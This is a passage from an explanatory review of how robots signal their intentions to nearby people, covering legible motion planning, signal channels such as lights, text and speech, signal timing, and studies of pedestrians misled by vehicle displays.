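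In that order, participants took 33 per cent less time to identify the cup with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 were quicker. In the first order, where the cups were far apart, legible motion made no difference. This fits the model, since a direct path already makes the goal clear when the alternatives lie in other directions.

Participants then lost much of the time they had saved. The total time to complete the order did not differ significantly between legible and predictable motion, although 15 of the 18 participants were faster with legible motion, so a small saving is likely. In videos, some people who had identified the cup early then hesitated and looked back at the robot to check. Twelve of the 18 preferred the legible motion, but ratings of fluency, trust and safety were not significantly higher for it.

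### What watchers count as efficient

All these calculations depend on knowing which movements a watcher considers efficient. Most people drew a straight line for the dot, but they disagreed about HERB, with some drawing straight lines and others drawing curves much like the exaggerated reach. HERB's direct reach matched their expectations no better than the exaggerated one.

Dragan and Srinivasa then asked five people without a technical background how they thought HERB would reach for the bottle. They got five different answers, and a robot with a single built-in cost function can't match them all. One person thought HERB's hand was so big that it would have to come from the right to avoid knocking over the other object. Another expected it to move one joint at a time, in two straight segments. A third thought it would grasp the bottle from above, and a fourth that it would push against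 the other object for support. The fifth also expected it to approach from the right, but because it would be more cautious than a human.

Asking people after a task what they had expected is unreliable. Participants in the tea study tended to rate the legible motion as more predictable than the direct one. Some described the legible motion as "direct" or "efficient", and some remembered the direct motion as heading for the other cup at first, which it had not done. When Dragan and colleagues showed videos to 16 other people who were not making tea, they chose the direct motion as the better match for their expectations about 70 per cent of the time. The tea makers seem to have concluded that they had expected the motion that helped them.

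Robots can also learn the observer model from people. *SLOT-V* (2022) learns it from robot movements that people have labelled, instead of assuming that everyone expects the shortest or smoothest path. However, someone has to collect the labels. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest instead teaching people how a particular robot moves. Their early results showed that familiarity helped with the squared-speed cost function, but much less with cost functions that produce less natural movement.

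### Where the watcher stands

The model also assumes that the watcher sees the robot's exact position at every moment. This is roughly true of someone looking down from above. *Point of View* (2026), which compares how people perceive the same robot from different positions, notes that developers most often use this top-down view to design and tune navigation. But a person standing beside the robot may see one bottle nearly behind the other. An exaggerated curve to the right is then mostly movement towards or away from them, and they can barely see it.

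Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa (2016), in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, dealt with this by projecting the path and the goals onto the flat image the watcher sees and calculating the cost there. From the side, the more distant bottle appears higher in the image, so the optimiser exaggerates the movement upwards to show that the arm is reaching for it. This has the same real cost as the sideways curve.

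In a test where 196 people watched a moving dot, the viewpoint-aware path was significantly more legible than the ordinary legible one. But near the end, when the dot came down towards its target, several people thought it had changed its mind.

The researchers then tested a simulated robot arm from two viewpoints, with 278 people. On average, 20 per cent of predictions were correct with the ordinary legible path and 44 per cent with the viewpoint-aware one. If people were choosing between two objects, as they were in the test with the dot, guessing would have got 50 per cent right. The ordinary path would then have led most of them to choose the wrong object, even though it was optimised to reveal the right one. The viewpoint-aware path would have corrected much of this but still done no better than chance. Nikolaidis and colleagues conclude that changing the arm's motion may not be enough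 for some viewpoints, and suggest moving the robot's head and torso as well.

Something may also block the watcher's view. While the robot is hidden, the watcher can only estimate its position from where it disappeared and how long ago, so the shape of the hidden path doesn't affect what they believe. Nikolaidis and colleagues have the robot take a direct route while hidden and exaggerate its movement only where people can see it. In their test, a large screen with a small window hid part of the scene. The ordinary legible path missed the window, while the new one went through it, and 94 people found the new one significantly easier to read. The two groups differed mainly while the robot was behind the screen or at the window, and did about equally well once it had come out.

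A waiter robot must also account for customers turning their heads. *Legibot* (Amirian, Abrini and Chetouani, 2024) presents a planner that keeps recalculating the route as people and obstacles move. It works out how the robot would normally drive to each table, then favours a route that resembles the one to the intended table and differs from the others. It ignores any stretch outside the customer's field of view, assumed to be 120 degrees wide, and penalises routes that leave it.

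Amirian and colleagues also drop the rule that early moments count most, because a customer who looks up late has missed them. Their planner gives more weight to moments when the robot is far from the right table relative to its distance from another one, because a customer at the other table is then most likely to think the food is theirs.

Several people may be watching a robot at once from different places. Amirian and colleagues cite earlier work in which tailoring the robot's route to one customer helped that customer identify its goal, but could make the goal harder for others to identify. The planner in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* adds up the legibility scores for all the watchers and can give some more weight than others. Each watcher's score counts only the part of the path they can see.

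One of its test scenes shows how much the field of view matters. The path that would have been clearest to a watcher who could see everything bypassed the region the actual watcher could see, and scored 0.333. A straight line scored 0.440 because it passed through that region. The new planner scored 0.452, hardly better, because staying in view longer also meant heading more towards the wrong goals. These scores were calculated without human participants. The planner also has no trust region, and its paths became increasingly extreme the longer it ran.

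### Learning when to exaggerate

Recent methods train neural networks on example paths. Many use diffusion, in which the network starts with random noise and removes it step by step until it has a path like those in its training data. Legibility Diffuser, which Bronars, Cheng and Xu published in 2024, steers this process away from the objects the robot is not going for. It always aims for the most legible path, even when the other objects are so far away that a straight line would be clear enough.

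Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, replaced this with a setting that runs from −1 for the most ambiguous path to 1 for the most legible. They generated varied curves and ranked them with a simplified observer model that uses only the hand's distance from each goal. They trained one network to draw a path for a given setting and a second to turn that path into robot movements.

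In simulation, the legibility score changed smoothly with the dial, and at the top setting the method matched Legibility Diffuser. The middle setting is harder to interpret. Shi and colleagues call it the most predictable, but it corresponds to the middle of their legibility ranking, and a path of medium legibility is not necessarily the most efficient.

*Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that chooses between legible and efficient movement itself, so a person doesn't have to set the balance. The robot computes an ellipse around the region between its hand and the target. If another object lies inside the ellipse, the robot switches on a small network trained on the most legible fifth of the example paths. Otherwise it uses one trained on the most efficient fifth. The main network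 stays unchanged.

They compared this with Legibility Diffuser and with Diffusion Policy, a standard method that does not account for legibility. The table gives results for a simulated arm reaching for one of two blocks. Separation measures how far the hand stays from the wrong block, especially early on, and efficiency is higher for shorter paths. Both are scaled to the range found in the training data.

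| Method | Separation, ambiguous scene | Efficiency, ambiguous scene | Separation, clear scene | Efficiency, clear scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| Legibility Diffuser | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Switching method | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.80 |

In ambiguous scenes, the switching method achieved somewhat less separation than Legibility Diffuser but lost much less efficiency. In clear scenes, it was the most efficient of the three. This fits the tea study's finding that legible motion helped only when the cups were close together. The researchers also ran the method on a real arm, where it took an average of 5 seconds to compute a movement. This would be slow for someone waiting to hand the robot something.

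Neither team tested its paths on people, and distance from the wrong object is a crude substitute. That distance keeps growing as the path becomes more exaggerated, whereas people watching the robot stopped benefiting at β = 40 and grew less confident at β = 320. The switching method has some protection against this because it is unlikely to produce a path more legible than its training examples. Jacquet Crétides and colleagues call this a limitation, but it also limits exaggeration, rather like a trust region. The protection depends on the quality of those examples, which a computer generated without anyone checking how people read them.

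Methods are also hard to compare when each has its own score. *A new approach to evaluating legibility* (2022) proposes testing the frameworks on one set of movements that does not depend on any of them, including with observers at three angles.

### Showing a belief about someone else's goal

Some robots get their goal from the user. In *shared autonomy*, for example, a person with a motor impairment may steer an assistive arm with a joystick while the robot infers which object they want and helps them reach it. The robot intends to reach the object it has inferred, so the user needs to know whether that inference is right. If two objects lie in the same direction and the arm takes the shortest path, the user can't tell which one it is heading for, and they have to keep steering even when the robot could finish the job alone.

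Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, made the arm's movement reveal this belief. Planning a whole legible path in advance would not work, because the user can push the joystick at any moment. They instead score each small movement, or action, as it comes:

Legibility of an action = log P(action | inferred goal) − log P(action | most easily confused other goal)

The probabilities come from a model of how a person steering towards each goal would move. A score near zero means the action would suit either object, and a high score means it clearly favours the inferred one. Thirty times a second, the robot picks the action with the best combination of legibility and progress towards the goal. A weight sets how much legibility counts, and setting it to zero gives ordinary shared autonomy.

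Twenty people tried this in a two-dimensional simulation with two targets close together. Halfway through each trial, the program paused and asked them whether the robot had understood their intention and which target it had inferred. The hallway study had no such direct test. With ordinary assistance, participants identified the robot's inferred target in 54 per cent of trials, little better than guessing. They identified it in 96 per cent of trials with a legibility weight of 5, and in 99 per cent with a weight of 10.

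The two questions are not independent, since someone who thinks the robot has misunderstood them will naturally name the other target. But the benefit is large on either question. People answered that the robot had understood them only 38 per cent of the time in the ordinary condition, compared with 96 and 99 per cent in the other two.

Raising the legibility weight from 5 to 10 did not significantly improve understanding. Participants rated collaboration about the same at both settings (7.00 and 6.95 out of 10), and some found the robot too assertive at the higher one.

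Fifteen people then used a real robot arm to reach for one of two boxes 8 centimetres apart. With legible assistance, they pushed the joystick 27 per cent less on average and rated the robot's behaviour more intuitive (8.25 out of 10, compared with 5.08). The task took 12 per cent longer, about 1.2 seconds. Liu and colleagues argue that people with motor impairments would often accept the extra time in return for less effort. That is plausible, but they do not report whether any participants had such an impairment.

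The most important case, in which the robot confidently infers the wrong object, is still untested. Legible movement should expose the mistake early enough for the user to correct it. But the robot also takes more control as it becomes more confident and gets closer to its target. At the settings used in these studies, the user's joystick gets only a fifth of the weight when the robot is certain and almost at the object. A user who noticed the mistake late would be pushing against the arm until the robot inferred a different object.

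## Adding lights, text, sound and speech

Movement alone is a poor way for a robot to tell people that it has a fault or needs someone to press the lift button, so designers add explicit signals for these messages.

*How to Communicate Robot Motion Intent* (Pascher, Schneegass and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 77 papers and sorted robots' messages into four types. A robot can announce its next movement, report its state, call for attention or give an instruction, such as asking someone to clear its path. Bystanders are usually busy with something else, so a robot often has to get their attention before they can take in any other message. Only 17 of the papers dealt with bystanders, compared with 47 on people supervising a robot, and only two had robots moving freely outdoors.

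### What each channel can carry

| Channel | Works best for | Who misses it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lights | Faults and other changes of state | People with low vision, or looking elsewhere | People don't know the code |
| Text | Almost any short message | People too far away, off to one side, or unable to read the language | People read it too late |
| Tones and horns | Calling for attention | Deaf people, and anyone in a noisy place or wearing headphones | People don't know what it is about or whom it is for |
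| Speech | Requests, reasons and directions | The same people, and those who don't know the language | It takes too long |
| Head turns and pointing | Directions and objects | People behind the robot | People may think the robot sees whatever its head faces |
| Vibration | One or two simple codes | Anyone not wearing the device | It needs training |

On a crowded pavement, sound can alert people who aren't looking at the robot. Cheon and Shin (2026), in *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, spent a week in each of two Seoul districts walking alongside commercial delivery robots. In the busier district, most people walked fast and looked straight ahead, so they noticed the knee-high robots late or nearly ran into them. They would probably have missed a light or a screen at that height too. The robots sounded a car horn or played a recording of the phrase in the paper's title. People almost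 always gave way, but the phrase is an instruction and doesn't indicate which side the robot will take.

The Seoul phrase is also long. Hsu, DeCastro and colleagues (2025), in *Timing the Message*, estimate that each spoken word takes about 0.3 seconds. At that rate the English version takes 2.1 seconds, and the first three words give people nothing to act on, though "Hello" may make them look. Hsu and colleagues compare two warnings to a driver: "Slow down!" takes 0.6 seconds but may cause the driver to brake too hard, while an 11-word sentence about a car entering from the right takes 3.3 seconds and may come too late. In their model, a listener starts to react after the word that makes the instruction clear, so people react sooner when the instruction comes before the reason. They tested their method only on simulated people.

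Lights are faster, but people have to know what they mean. In *Unclogging Our Arteries*, Hart, Mirsky and colleagues (2019) had a robot and one participant at a time approach each other along the middle of a narrow test hallway. When they were 4 metres apart, the robot signalled that it would move to its left, and at 2.75 metres it moved. Some participants saw LEDs blink on that side, like a car's indicator, and others saw a head on a screen turn that way. Because pedestrians in North America usually pass on the right, anyone who missed the signal and followed custom would end up in the robot's way.

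All 11 people who saw the LEDs came within a metre of the robot, which counted as a conflict, as did 8 of the 16 who saw the head turn. If person and robot were closing at 1.5 metres per second, people had only about 0.8 seconds between the start of the signal and the robot's turn. That is enough time for the LEDs to blink once or twice, but the head took 1.5 seconds to finish turning. In earlier work, the same group found that people understood the LEDs without any explanation once they had watched the robot use them in an ordinary turn, though that robot also signalled from 7 metres away. A robot can only give this "passive demonstration" if it recognises newcomers and has a reason to turn before the signal matters.

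The head had no effect on what the robot could detect. People find it easy to understand because other people look where they are going, but for the same reason it may give them a false idea of what the robot sees.

### Four channels on one robot

These studies used different robots and tasks, so their results can't be used to rank the channels. *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (Cohen, Bharath and colleagues, 2026) compared four channels on one robot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot. The researchers, most of them at the MIT Media Lab, made 78 clips of about ten seconds each. The clips showed Spot meeting a pedestrian at a crosswalk, turning, passing someone or starting to move.

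Spot leaned or reached to the side before a turn, stretched forward before moving ahead, and bowed, crouched or sat to give way. Lights on an added display indicated a direction or signalled that the robot was yielding. Text and a synthetic voice used the same phrases, such as "TURNING LEFT" and "PEDESTRIAN CROSSING". Some clips combined signals that agreed, and others combined signals that conflicted, such as text for a right turn with the body twisting left.

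The researchers recruited 210 people online, and each watched ten clips. After each clip, participants predicted what the robot would do next. The options were turning left, turning right, moving straight ahead, letting the pedestrian go first, stopping (or staying stopped), and "other". Participants also used seven-point scales to rate their confidence in the answer and how much they would trust the robot to move safely around people.

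With no signal, about 14 per cent of predictions were correct, which is no better than picking one of the six options at random (17 per cent). Accuracy rose to 44 per cent with body movement, 58 per cent with lights, 82 per cent with audio and 88 per cent with text. A silent robot may be easier to read on a real pavement, where people would see the turn begin. Cohen and colleagues kept the robot's underlying path the same across the clips of each situation, so viewers could not tell from the path which way it would turn.

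Text and speech probably did so well partly because the test suited them. The phrase "TURNING LEFT" is almost word for word one of the answers. The body movements were a first attempt, and nobody had optimised them the way planners optimise legible motion.

Combining explicit signals didn't make people more accurate. The researchers suggest that there was little room for improvement, or that several signals at once are harder to take in. But Pascher and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a robot and a person picked objects from shared bins, and people did better when the robot both moved legibly and displayed the number of its next bin than when it did only one. A second channel also helps when someone can't perceive the first, for instance because they are deaf or the street is noisy. A survey in which everyone can see and hear every signal can't measure this benefit.

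### Confident without a signal, trusting despite a contradiction

People who saw no signal rated their confidence at about 4.7 out of 7, although they were right only one time in seven. With body movement, they were right three times as often but slightly less confident, at about 4.2. A likely reason is that people confidently assume a robot that gives no signal will carry on as before, whereas a bow or a lean makes them aware that they are interpreting something. Confidence was highest, at about 6.1, when two explicit signals agreed, although people were no more accurate than with one.

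Asking people how sure they are is therefore a poor way to find out whether they have understood. The result also matters when deciding whether to leave a robot without signals. People who know they can't tell what a robot will do may wait or keep their distance, but people who are fairly sure it will go straight on may step into its path.

Contradictory signals had less effect than the researchers expected. They lowered confidence compared with signals that agreed, but not below its level when the robot gave no signal. The drop was larger when the robot's body contradicted a light, text or voice than when two explicit signals contradicted each other. Trust fell only slightly. It was lowest, at about 4.5, when the robot gave no signal, but none of the differences in trust between conditions was statistically significant.

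If this holds outside the survey, a designer can't rely on people to become wary when a robot's signals conflict. People might still mostly trust a robot with a faulty display. However, participants only watched short clips and never had to get out of the way, so conflicting signals had no consequences for them.

Hart and colleagues measured the effect of contradictory gaze between people in a busy university hallway. Two researchers walked directly towards strangers while looking either the way they intended to go or the opposite way. They bumped into, brushed against or had to dodge the other person in 13 of 43 encounters (30 per cent) when their gaze was truthful, and in 36 of 73 (49 per cent) when it was false. A contradictory signal can evidently make it harder for people to pass each other even if it would hardly change a trust rating.

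The clips also made the signals unusually easy to perceive. Cohen and colleagues enlarged the display so it was clearly visible in every video, and introduced participants to the robot and its signals with a diagram and an example question. The accuracy figures therefore apply to people who are watching the robot, can see and hear it well, and know that it signals. They don't measure how many passers-by would notice the text, read it from the side or react in time. The researchers warn that explicit signals may look more effective in online video than they are in person.

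### The same messages on screen and in a museum

Schreiter and colleagues tested that concern by presenting the same messages online and in the Munich museum, with either the LED strip or the small humanoid. The table gives the share of people who chose the intended answer, with the online and museum results combined.

| Message | Lights | Humanoid | Correct, lights | Correct, humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
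| Needs attention | White, pulsing twice a second | Waves and asks for assistance | 39% | 85% |
| Turning left | Yellow, sweeping along the strip | Turns its head, points and says "Turning left." | 33% | 77% |
| Fault | Red, pulsing once a second | Shakes its head, crosses its arms and reports an error | 77% | 91% |
| Path blocked | Red, pulsing once a second | Looks and points at the obstacle and asks people to clear it | 77% | 54% |

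A fifth message, that the robot was idle, was a green pulse on the base or a seated humanoid.

The red light did well because people already associate red with faults. The yellow light imitated a car's indicator, but most people did not recognise it on a robot. Even the humanoid's 77 per cent for turning is less useful than it looks, because the intended answer was "announced to turn", which leaves out the direction a pedestrian needs to know.

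The lights' apparent advantage in the last row depends on the choice of answers. The researchers counted "an error occurred" as correct for the blocked path, and no answer mentioned clearing an obstacle. Someone who understood the humanoid's request might well have chosen "tried to get attention". The red light was the same for a fault and a blocked path, so nobody could have learned from it that the robot needed help with an obstacle. When the researchers removed the humanoid's speech and left only its gestures, the share choosing "error" fell from 54 to 28 per cent.

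On average, 65 per cent of answers were correct online and 35 per cent in the museum. This gap was larger than the one between the humanoid (55 per cent) and the lights (42 per cent). Accuracy fell more in the museum for the lights than for the humanoid, so an online test alone would have overstated how well people understood the lights. The exception was the green idle light, which people understood about equally well in both places.

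These averages are hard to reconcile with the rates for single messages. Even if nobody had understood the seated humanoid, the five messages would average 61 per cent, not the reported 55. The messages were clearly harder to understand in the museum, but the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

Schreiter and colleagues attribute the drop to noise, distractions and differing viewing angles. Online participants could also replay each video, while museum visitors watched in groups of 5 to 30 and saw each message once. The museum was still an easier setting than a street, because the researchers screened off the area and played a sound at the start and end of every message, so visitors knew when to pay attention.

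### Choosing and timing a signal

According to Schreiter and colleagues, standards for industrial robots so far give designers little guidance on turning a message into a signal that people can read. ISO (2024), the international standards body, lists signals from robots to people as a separate topic in an overview of mobile robots in public areas. The evidence above suggests the following steps, though none of these studies tested them together.

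1. Decide what the person needs to do, and signal only what helps them do it. In the hallway study by Goyal and colleagues, this was the side on which the robot would pass and not its destination.
2. Check whether movement is enough. Che, Okamura and Sadigh (2018), in *Efficient and Trustworthy Social Navigation Via Explicit and Implicit Robot-Human Communication*, built a planner for a robot whose path crosses a person's. It predicts how the person will react with and without a signal. In simulation, it signalled only when it was unclear who should go first, and stayed silent when one of them would obviously arrive earlier.
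3. Choose a code that people already know. Words suit turns and requests, and red suits faults. If some people will miss that channel, send the same message on a second one. The planner by Che and colleagues used a wearable device, with one long vibration for "robot first" and three short ones for "person first". Everyone learned this code, but a passer-by has no such device.
4. Get attention first if the person may not be looking. A tone is enough for most people. Pascher and colleagues describe an assistive robot for deaf users that gently bumps into them.
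5. Take the message from the plan that the robot is executing. In *Trust Through Transparency*, a 2025 paper on a navigation robot, the instructions to the language model were to describe the robot's view and end with a "random suitable rerouting phrase". Such a robot could announce one detour while its planner takes another.
6. Work backwards from the moment when the person must have moved, and signal early enough.

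The last step is to calculate how far away the robot must start signalling. Suppose a person walks at 1.3 metres per second towards a robot moving at 0.5 metres per second, so they approach each other at 1.8 metres per second. If a tone takes half a second, "Turning left" takes 0.6 seconds, and the person needs one second to react and another to step aside, the total is 3.1 seconds. The robot must therefore start signalling when they are at least 5.6 metres apart. With a seven-word phrase that ends with the instruction, the distance would be 8.3 metres.

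The robot in Hart's study could reliably detect people only within about 4 metres. A robot with that limit should slow down, use a shorter message or give way. Signalling too early is also a problem, because the plan has more time to change after the signal. For self-driving cars, *What Timing for an Automated Vehicle to Make Pedestrians Understand* (2020) suggests making the intention clear about half a second after a pedestrian notices the car, but bases this figure on a small share of the participants' answers.

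### When the plan changes after the signal

A robot that replans many times a second will sometimes abandon a manoeuvre it has already announced. Fernandez Castro, Clodic and colleagues (2019), in *Commitments in Human-Robot Interaction*, suggest treating announcements as commitments, which create expectations that people feel entitled to enforce. They distinguish these from mere predictions. People who predict that a friend will order her usual beer are at most surprised when she orders something else, but they want a justification when someone breaks a commitment. A robot that breaks one should therefore notice, acknowledge it and repair the situation. They had not yet implemented this theoretical proposal.

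The simplest way to apply it is to break fewer commitments. A robot can wait to signal until its plan has settled. It can then keep to that plan even if a slightly faster route opens up, unless safety requires a change.

If the robot must change its plan after signalling, it should slow down or stop first, because people may already be acting on the old signal. It should immediately switch off the old light or cut the sentence short, as the system by Hsu and colleagues can do in the middle of a message. The correction should go out on every channel that carried the original. Otherwise, someone who saw the light but can't hear the speech will still believe the old signal. Movement alone may correct the belief too slowly. In a model by Che and colleagues, a robot signals that it will go first and then slows down to yield. The person believes the signal at first and changes their mind only as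 they watch the robot slow down, though the researchers did not measure this belief in people.

The robot should then check where people have gone before it moves. Brown and colleagues filmed an airport cleaning robot that halted directly in front of a couple and a mother with her child. After a few seconds, both groups began to walk around it. The robot then set off into the new path of the mother and child, and she had to pull the child almost into a run to get past. People had taken the robot's halt as yielding, although it had given no explicit signal.

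Some corrections come too late to be useful. In *Movement Information from a Robotic Effector Influences Human Performance During Object Handovers* (2025), a robot handed people a peg, rotating it to show how they would have to grasp it. When the rotation came late, people moved more slowly and missed the peg more often, possibly because the robot held it in place for only 0.55 seconds. If a person won't have time to respond to a correction, the robot should stay where it is or hold the object still for longer.

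A short reason helps when the change is surprising. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) asked 33 people about a kitchen robot that did unexpected things, such as opening the dishwasher before it had collected the cups. The more surprised people were, the more likely they were to want an explanation. Explanations that gave the relevant circumstance, such as that the robot can't open the dishwasher with its hands full, scored 4.38 out of 5 for usefulness, while those that only named the action scored 1.53. But a person in the robot's path needs the action first, so "Turning right, the left is blocked" is better than "The left is blocked, turning right".

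Acknowledging the mistake seems to help too, within limits. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), people rated a robot more favourably after a planning failure if it showed full awareness of the failure than if it showed none. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), an apology improved how people felt about the interaction but only partly restored their belief that the robot was reliable. The share of people willing to let it try again fell from 90 per cent after one failure to 63 per cent after two. The study recommends that after repeated errors a robot should ask a person for confirmation or switch to a safer fallback. In a corridor, the robot could stop at the side and let everyone pass before it announces anything else.

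## Testing whether people read the robot correctly

The most direct way to find out what someone expects a robot to do is to stop it partway through a movement and ask. Researchers can freeze a video, blank out a headset or halt a real robot, then have the person choose from a fixed list, such as "it will wait for me" or "it will go first". The right answer is what the robot's controller was about to do. (The museum study by Schreiter and colleagues used the designers' intended message instead.)

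A test should report separately how often people make a *dangerous misreading*, which is believing that a robot will give way when it won't. A high overall score can hide these errors. Suppose a robot gives way in 80 of 100 trials. Someone who always answers "it will wait" scores 80 per cent without looking at the signal, but is wrong all 20 times that the robot goes first. Those are the errors that get people hurt, whereas someone who wrongly expects the robot to go first only loses a few seconds.

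| Measure | What it captures | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction partway through a movement | What people expect the robot to do | The list of answers gives hints, and the pause gives people time to think |
| Time to a correct answer | Whether they work it out early | Some people guess, and others wait until they are certain |
| Confidence compared with accuracy | Whether they know when they don't know | People use rating scales differently |
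| Trust rating | How willing they feel to rely on the robot | A run of good outcomes raises it, whatever people have understood |
| Their own movement | What they do about the robot | The robot may simply have moved out of the way |

A correct answer is only useful if it leaves time to act. If a pedestrian needs two seconds to react and step aside, the relevant measure is the share of people who answer correctly at least two seconds before the robot arrives. The average time of correct answers doesn't show this, because it leaves out everyone who answered incorrectly.

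Confidence is easiest to check if people state it as a probability. The Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts, is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who is 90 per cent sure the robot will wait scores 0.01 if it waits and 0.81 if it doesn't, while someone who says 50 per cent scores 0.25 either way. Lower scores are better, so the measure penalises confident mistakes far more than admitted uncertainty.

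People's own movement is the hardest measure to interpret. In the hallway study by Goyal and colleagues, people may have walked more smoothly just because the robot moved over. Researchers can test whether people rely on a signal by making it contradict the robot's movement and seeing which of the two people follow.

### Screens, simulators, laboratories and streets

Online videos can reach hundreds of people cheaply and show whether people understand a signal they are already looking at, but not what they would do in response. In *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians' Trust*, Hensch, Kreißig and colleagues (2022) showed 36 people videos of a car approaching through a car park with a light edited into its windscreen. Ratings of the light rose after people had seen it match the car's movement, and fell after several mismatches. People aged 65 and over rated it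 more favourably than younger people throughout. It would be worrying if they also followed a wrong signal more often, but nobody in the study had to decide whether to walk.

In virtual reality, people do have to decide whether to cross, and researchers can safely send a car that gives a false signal towards them. But participants know the car can't hurt them. In *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues, 2020), seven of 60 participants repeatedly walked in front of cars that weren't stopping, and the researchers left them out of the analysis because people don't cross real roads like that.

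Tests with a real machine on a closed site add its noise, its weight and some actual fear, though the machine usually moves slowly. *Importance of Instruction for Pedestrian–Automated Driving Vehicle Interaction* (Liu, Hirayama and Watanabe, 2021) used a Toyota Prius that looked driverless because mirror film hid the driver. The car averaged 4 kilometres per hour around an underground car park. That speed makes the experiment safe enough, but it also gives people plenty of time to correct a mistake.

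Only field observation can show whether passers-by notice a signal and what they do once they are used to the robot. But it is a poor way to learn what they believed. Someone who walks around a stopped robot may have understood that it was waiting, or may just have wanted to get past. Researchers can't ask during the encounter without changing it, and they shouldn't show false signals to people who haven't agreed to take part.

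Some evidence suggests that people feel similarly around simulated and real vehicles. *eHMI*, a 2021 review of displays on automated vehicles, describes work on automated shuttle buses at a Dutch campus. In both surveys and virtual reality, pedestrians felt safe near the shuttles but didn't trust crossing in front of one on an unmarked stretch of road. Surveys can't show whether people also walk the same way in both settings.

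### Displays that contradicted the car

An *external display* is a set of lights or a screen on a vehicle that shows signals to people outside it. Much of the evidence on wrong signals comes from research on these displays, because a pedestrian who believes a false signal may walk in front of a car.

*Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles* (Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz, 2019) describes a study in which 18 people wearing headsets met a car that showed a green walking figure if it was going to stop and a yellow hand if it wasn't. For nine of them, the display contradicted what the car did in the ninth of 12 trials. None of the nine stepped into the road.

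This is only weakly reassuring, because few participants faced a dangerous contradiction. The study alternated two kinds between participants, so only four or five of the nine can have seen the green figure on a car that kept going. The others saw a yellow hand on a car that then stopped, so they waited unnecessarily. When none of five people makes a dangerous misreading, the true rate could still be as high as 45 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

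Kaleefathullah and colleagues ran a larger test at the University of Leeds, in a room where projectors surround the participant with a virtual street. The consent form explained that a pulsing white band of light on the car meant that it was yielding, and that a car without the light might or might not yield. In the first 36 trials, 18 cars lit up and all of them yielded. In the 37th trial, the light came on when the car was 38 metres away, but the car carried on at 30 miles per hour, which gave people 2.8 seconds before it reached them.

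Kaleefathullah and colleagues found that 19 of the 53 people in the analysis (36 per cent) were on the road when the car passed. This had happened in only four of the 636 earlier trials with a car that had no light and didn't stop. The comparison slightly exaggerates the difference, because the researchers left out the seven people who ignored such cars most often. But the gap is so large that the light must have led most of the 19 to step into the road.

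For about half the participants, the light normally came on a second before the car started to brake, and for the rest it came on a second after. The researchers had expected people used to the early light to be more likely to walk out when it was false, but the rates were almost identical (10 of 28 and 9 of 25).

After 12 more ordinary trials, the light gave a false signal again. None of the 28 people in the early group was on the road, compared with five of the 25 in the late group. Kaleefathullah and colleagues suggest that the early group had learned to wait and check that the car was slowing, and these participants did cross later after the first failure. That explanation is a guess, and zero out of 28 is still compatible with a true rate of about 10 per cent.

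The two experiments don't necessarily conflict. If the true rate of stepping out were 36 per cent, there would still be about a one in nine chance that nobody in a group of five stepped out. Holländer's car was also slower, so people had more time to see that it wasn't braking.

The Leeds figure is not an estimate for real streets, however. In pilot tests, some people overlooked the original light, so the researchers made it brighter. Passers-by can't follow a light they don't notice, and they may not take it as permission to cross if nobody has explained it to them. The light on a real car could also mislead someone even when working correctly, for example if the car is going to stop for another pedestrian further down the road.

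### Why trust can rise without understanding

Trust grows with good outcomes. Someone who has relied on a car's light to cross the road safely 18 times has good reason to trust it. But they might believe the light means that the car has seen them, that it is stopping for somebody, or that it physically can't move while the light is on. Each of these beliefs predicts a safe crossing, so the crossings don't show which one is right, and the person can come to trust the light more while misunderstanding what it means.

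People don't necessarily correct the mistake after a single failure. In the Leeds experiment, average trust fell to about 2 out of 10 right after each false signal, then largely recovered in the next ordinary trials. In the study by Holländer and colleagues, trust recovered within one trial, and at the end seven of the nine people who had seen a contradictory display said the car had behaved as they expected.

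People may also misjudge how well they understood a robot, so asking them doesn't solve the problem. In *eHMI for All*, Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026) had 40 people meet automated cars in virtual reality as pedestrians, drivers and cyclists. On some trials, a cyan band blinked when the car was giving way. With this display, average trust rose from 2.97 to 3.72 out of 5, and self-rated understanding from 3.11 to 3.93. But the display was never wrong, and the researchers did not ask anyone to predict what a car would do next, so the ratings can't show whether people understood the cars correctly.

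The study also can't show whether the light was self-explanatory. The main text says nobody explained it to participants, but the instructions in the appendix told them that the LED strip would blink as soon as the car intended to let them cross.

What people did depended on their role. With the display, drivers entered the junction 1.3 seconds sooner on average, cyclists entered it 1.4 seconds later, and pedestrians showed no significant change. The display raised trust in all three roles, so a trust rating would not have predicted whether someone would speed up or hold back. The cyclists' delay could mean that they were being careful, or that they were busy looking at the light. (The MIT clips with contradictory signals are a further warning, since those contradictions hardly lowered people's trust.)

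### True signals on a two-lane road

A display can also mislead people without malfunctioning. In *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026), 45 people wearing headsets crossed two lanes of automated traffic where only the cars in one lane yielded. Some displays gave the pedestrian advice ("Walk" or "Stop"), and others described the car ("Braking" or "Driving").

The most misleading combination was a yielding car in the far lane that displayed "Walk" while cars without displays kept coming in the near lane. By the researchers' criterion, it misled 24 of the 45 people (53 per cent), compared with five (11 per cent) when the far car displayed "Braking". When the yielding car was in the near lane and the other cars were in the far lane, "Walk" misled 42 per cent and "Braking" 16 per cent.

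"Braking" accurately described the car with the display, but whether "Walk" was good advice also depended on the other cars on the road. Participants rated the displays that gave advice as more useful and more satisfying than the ones that described the car, so a designer relying on those ratings would have chosen the wording that misled more people.

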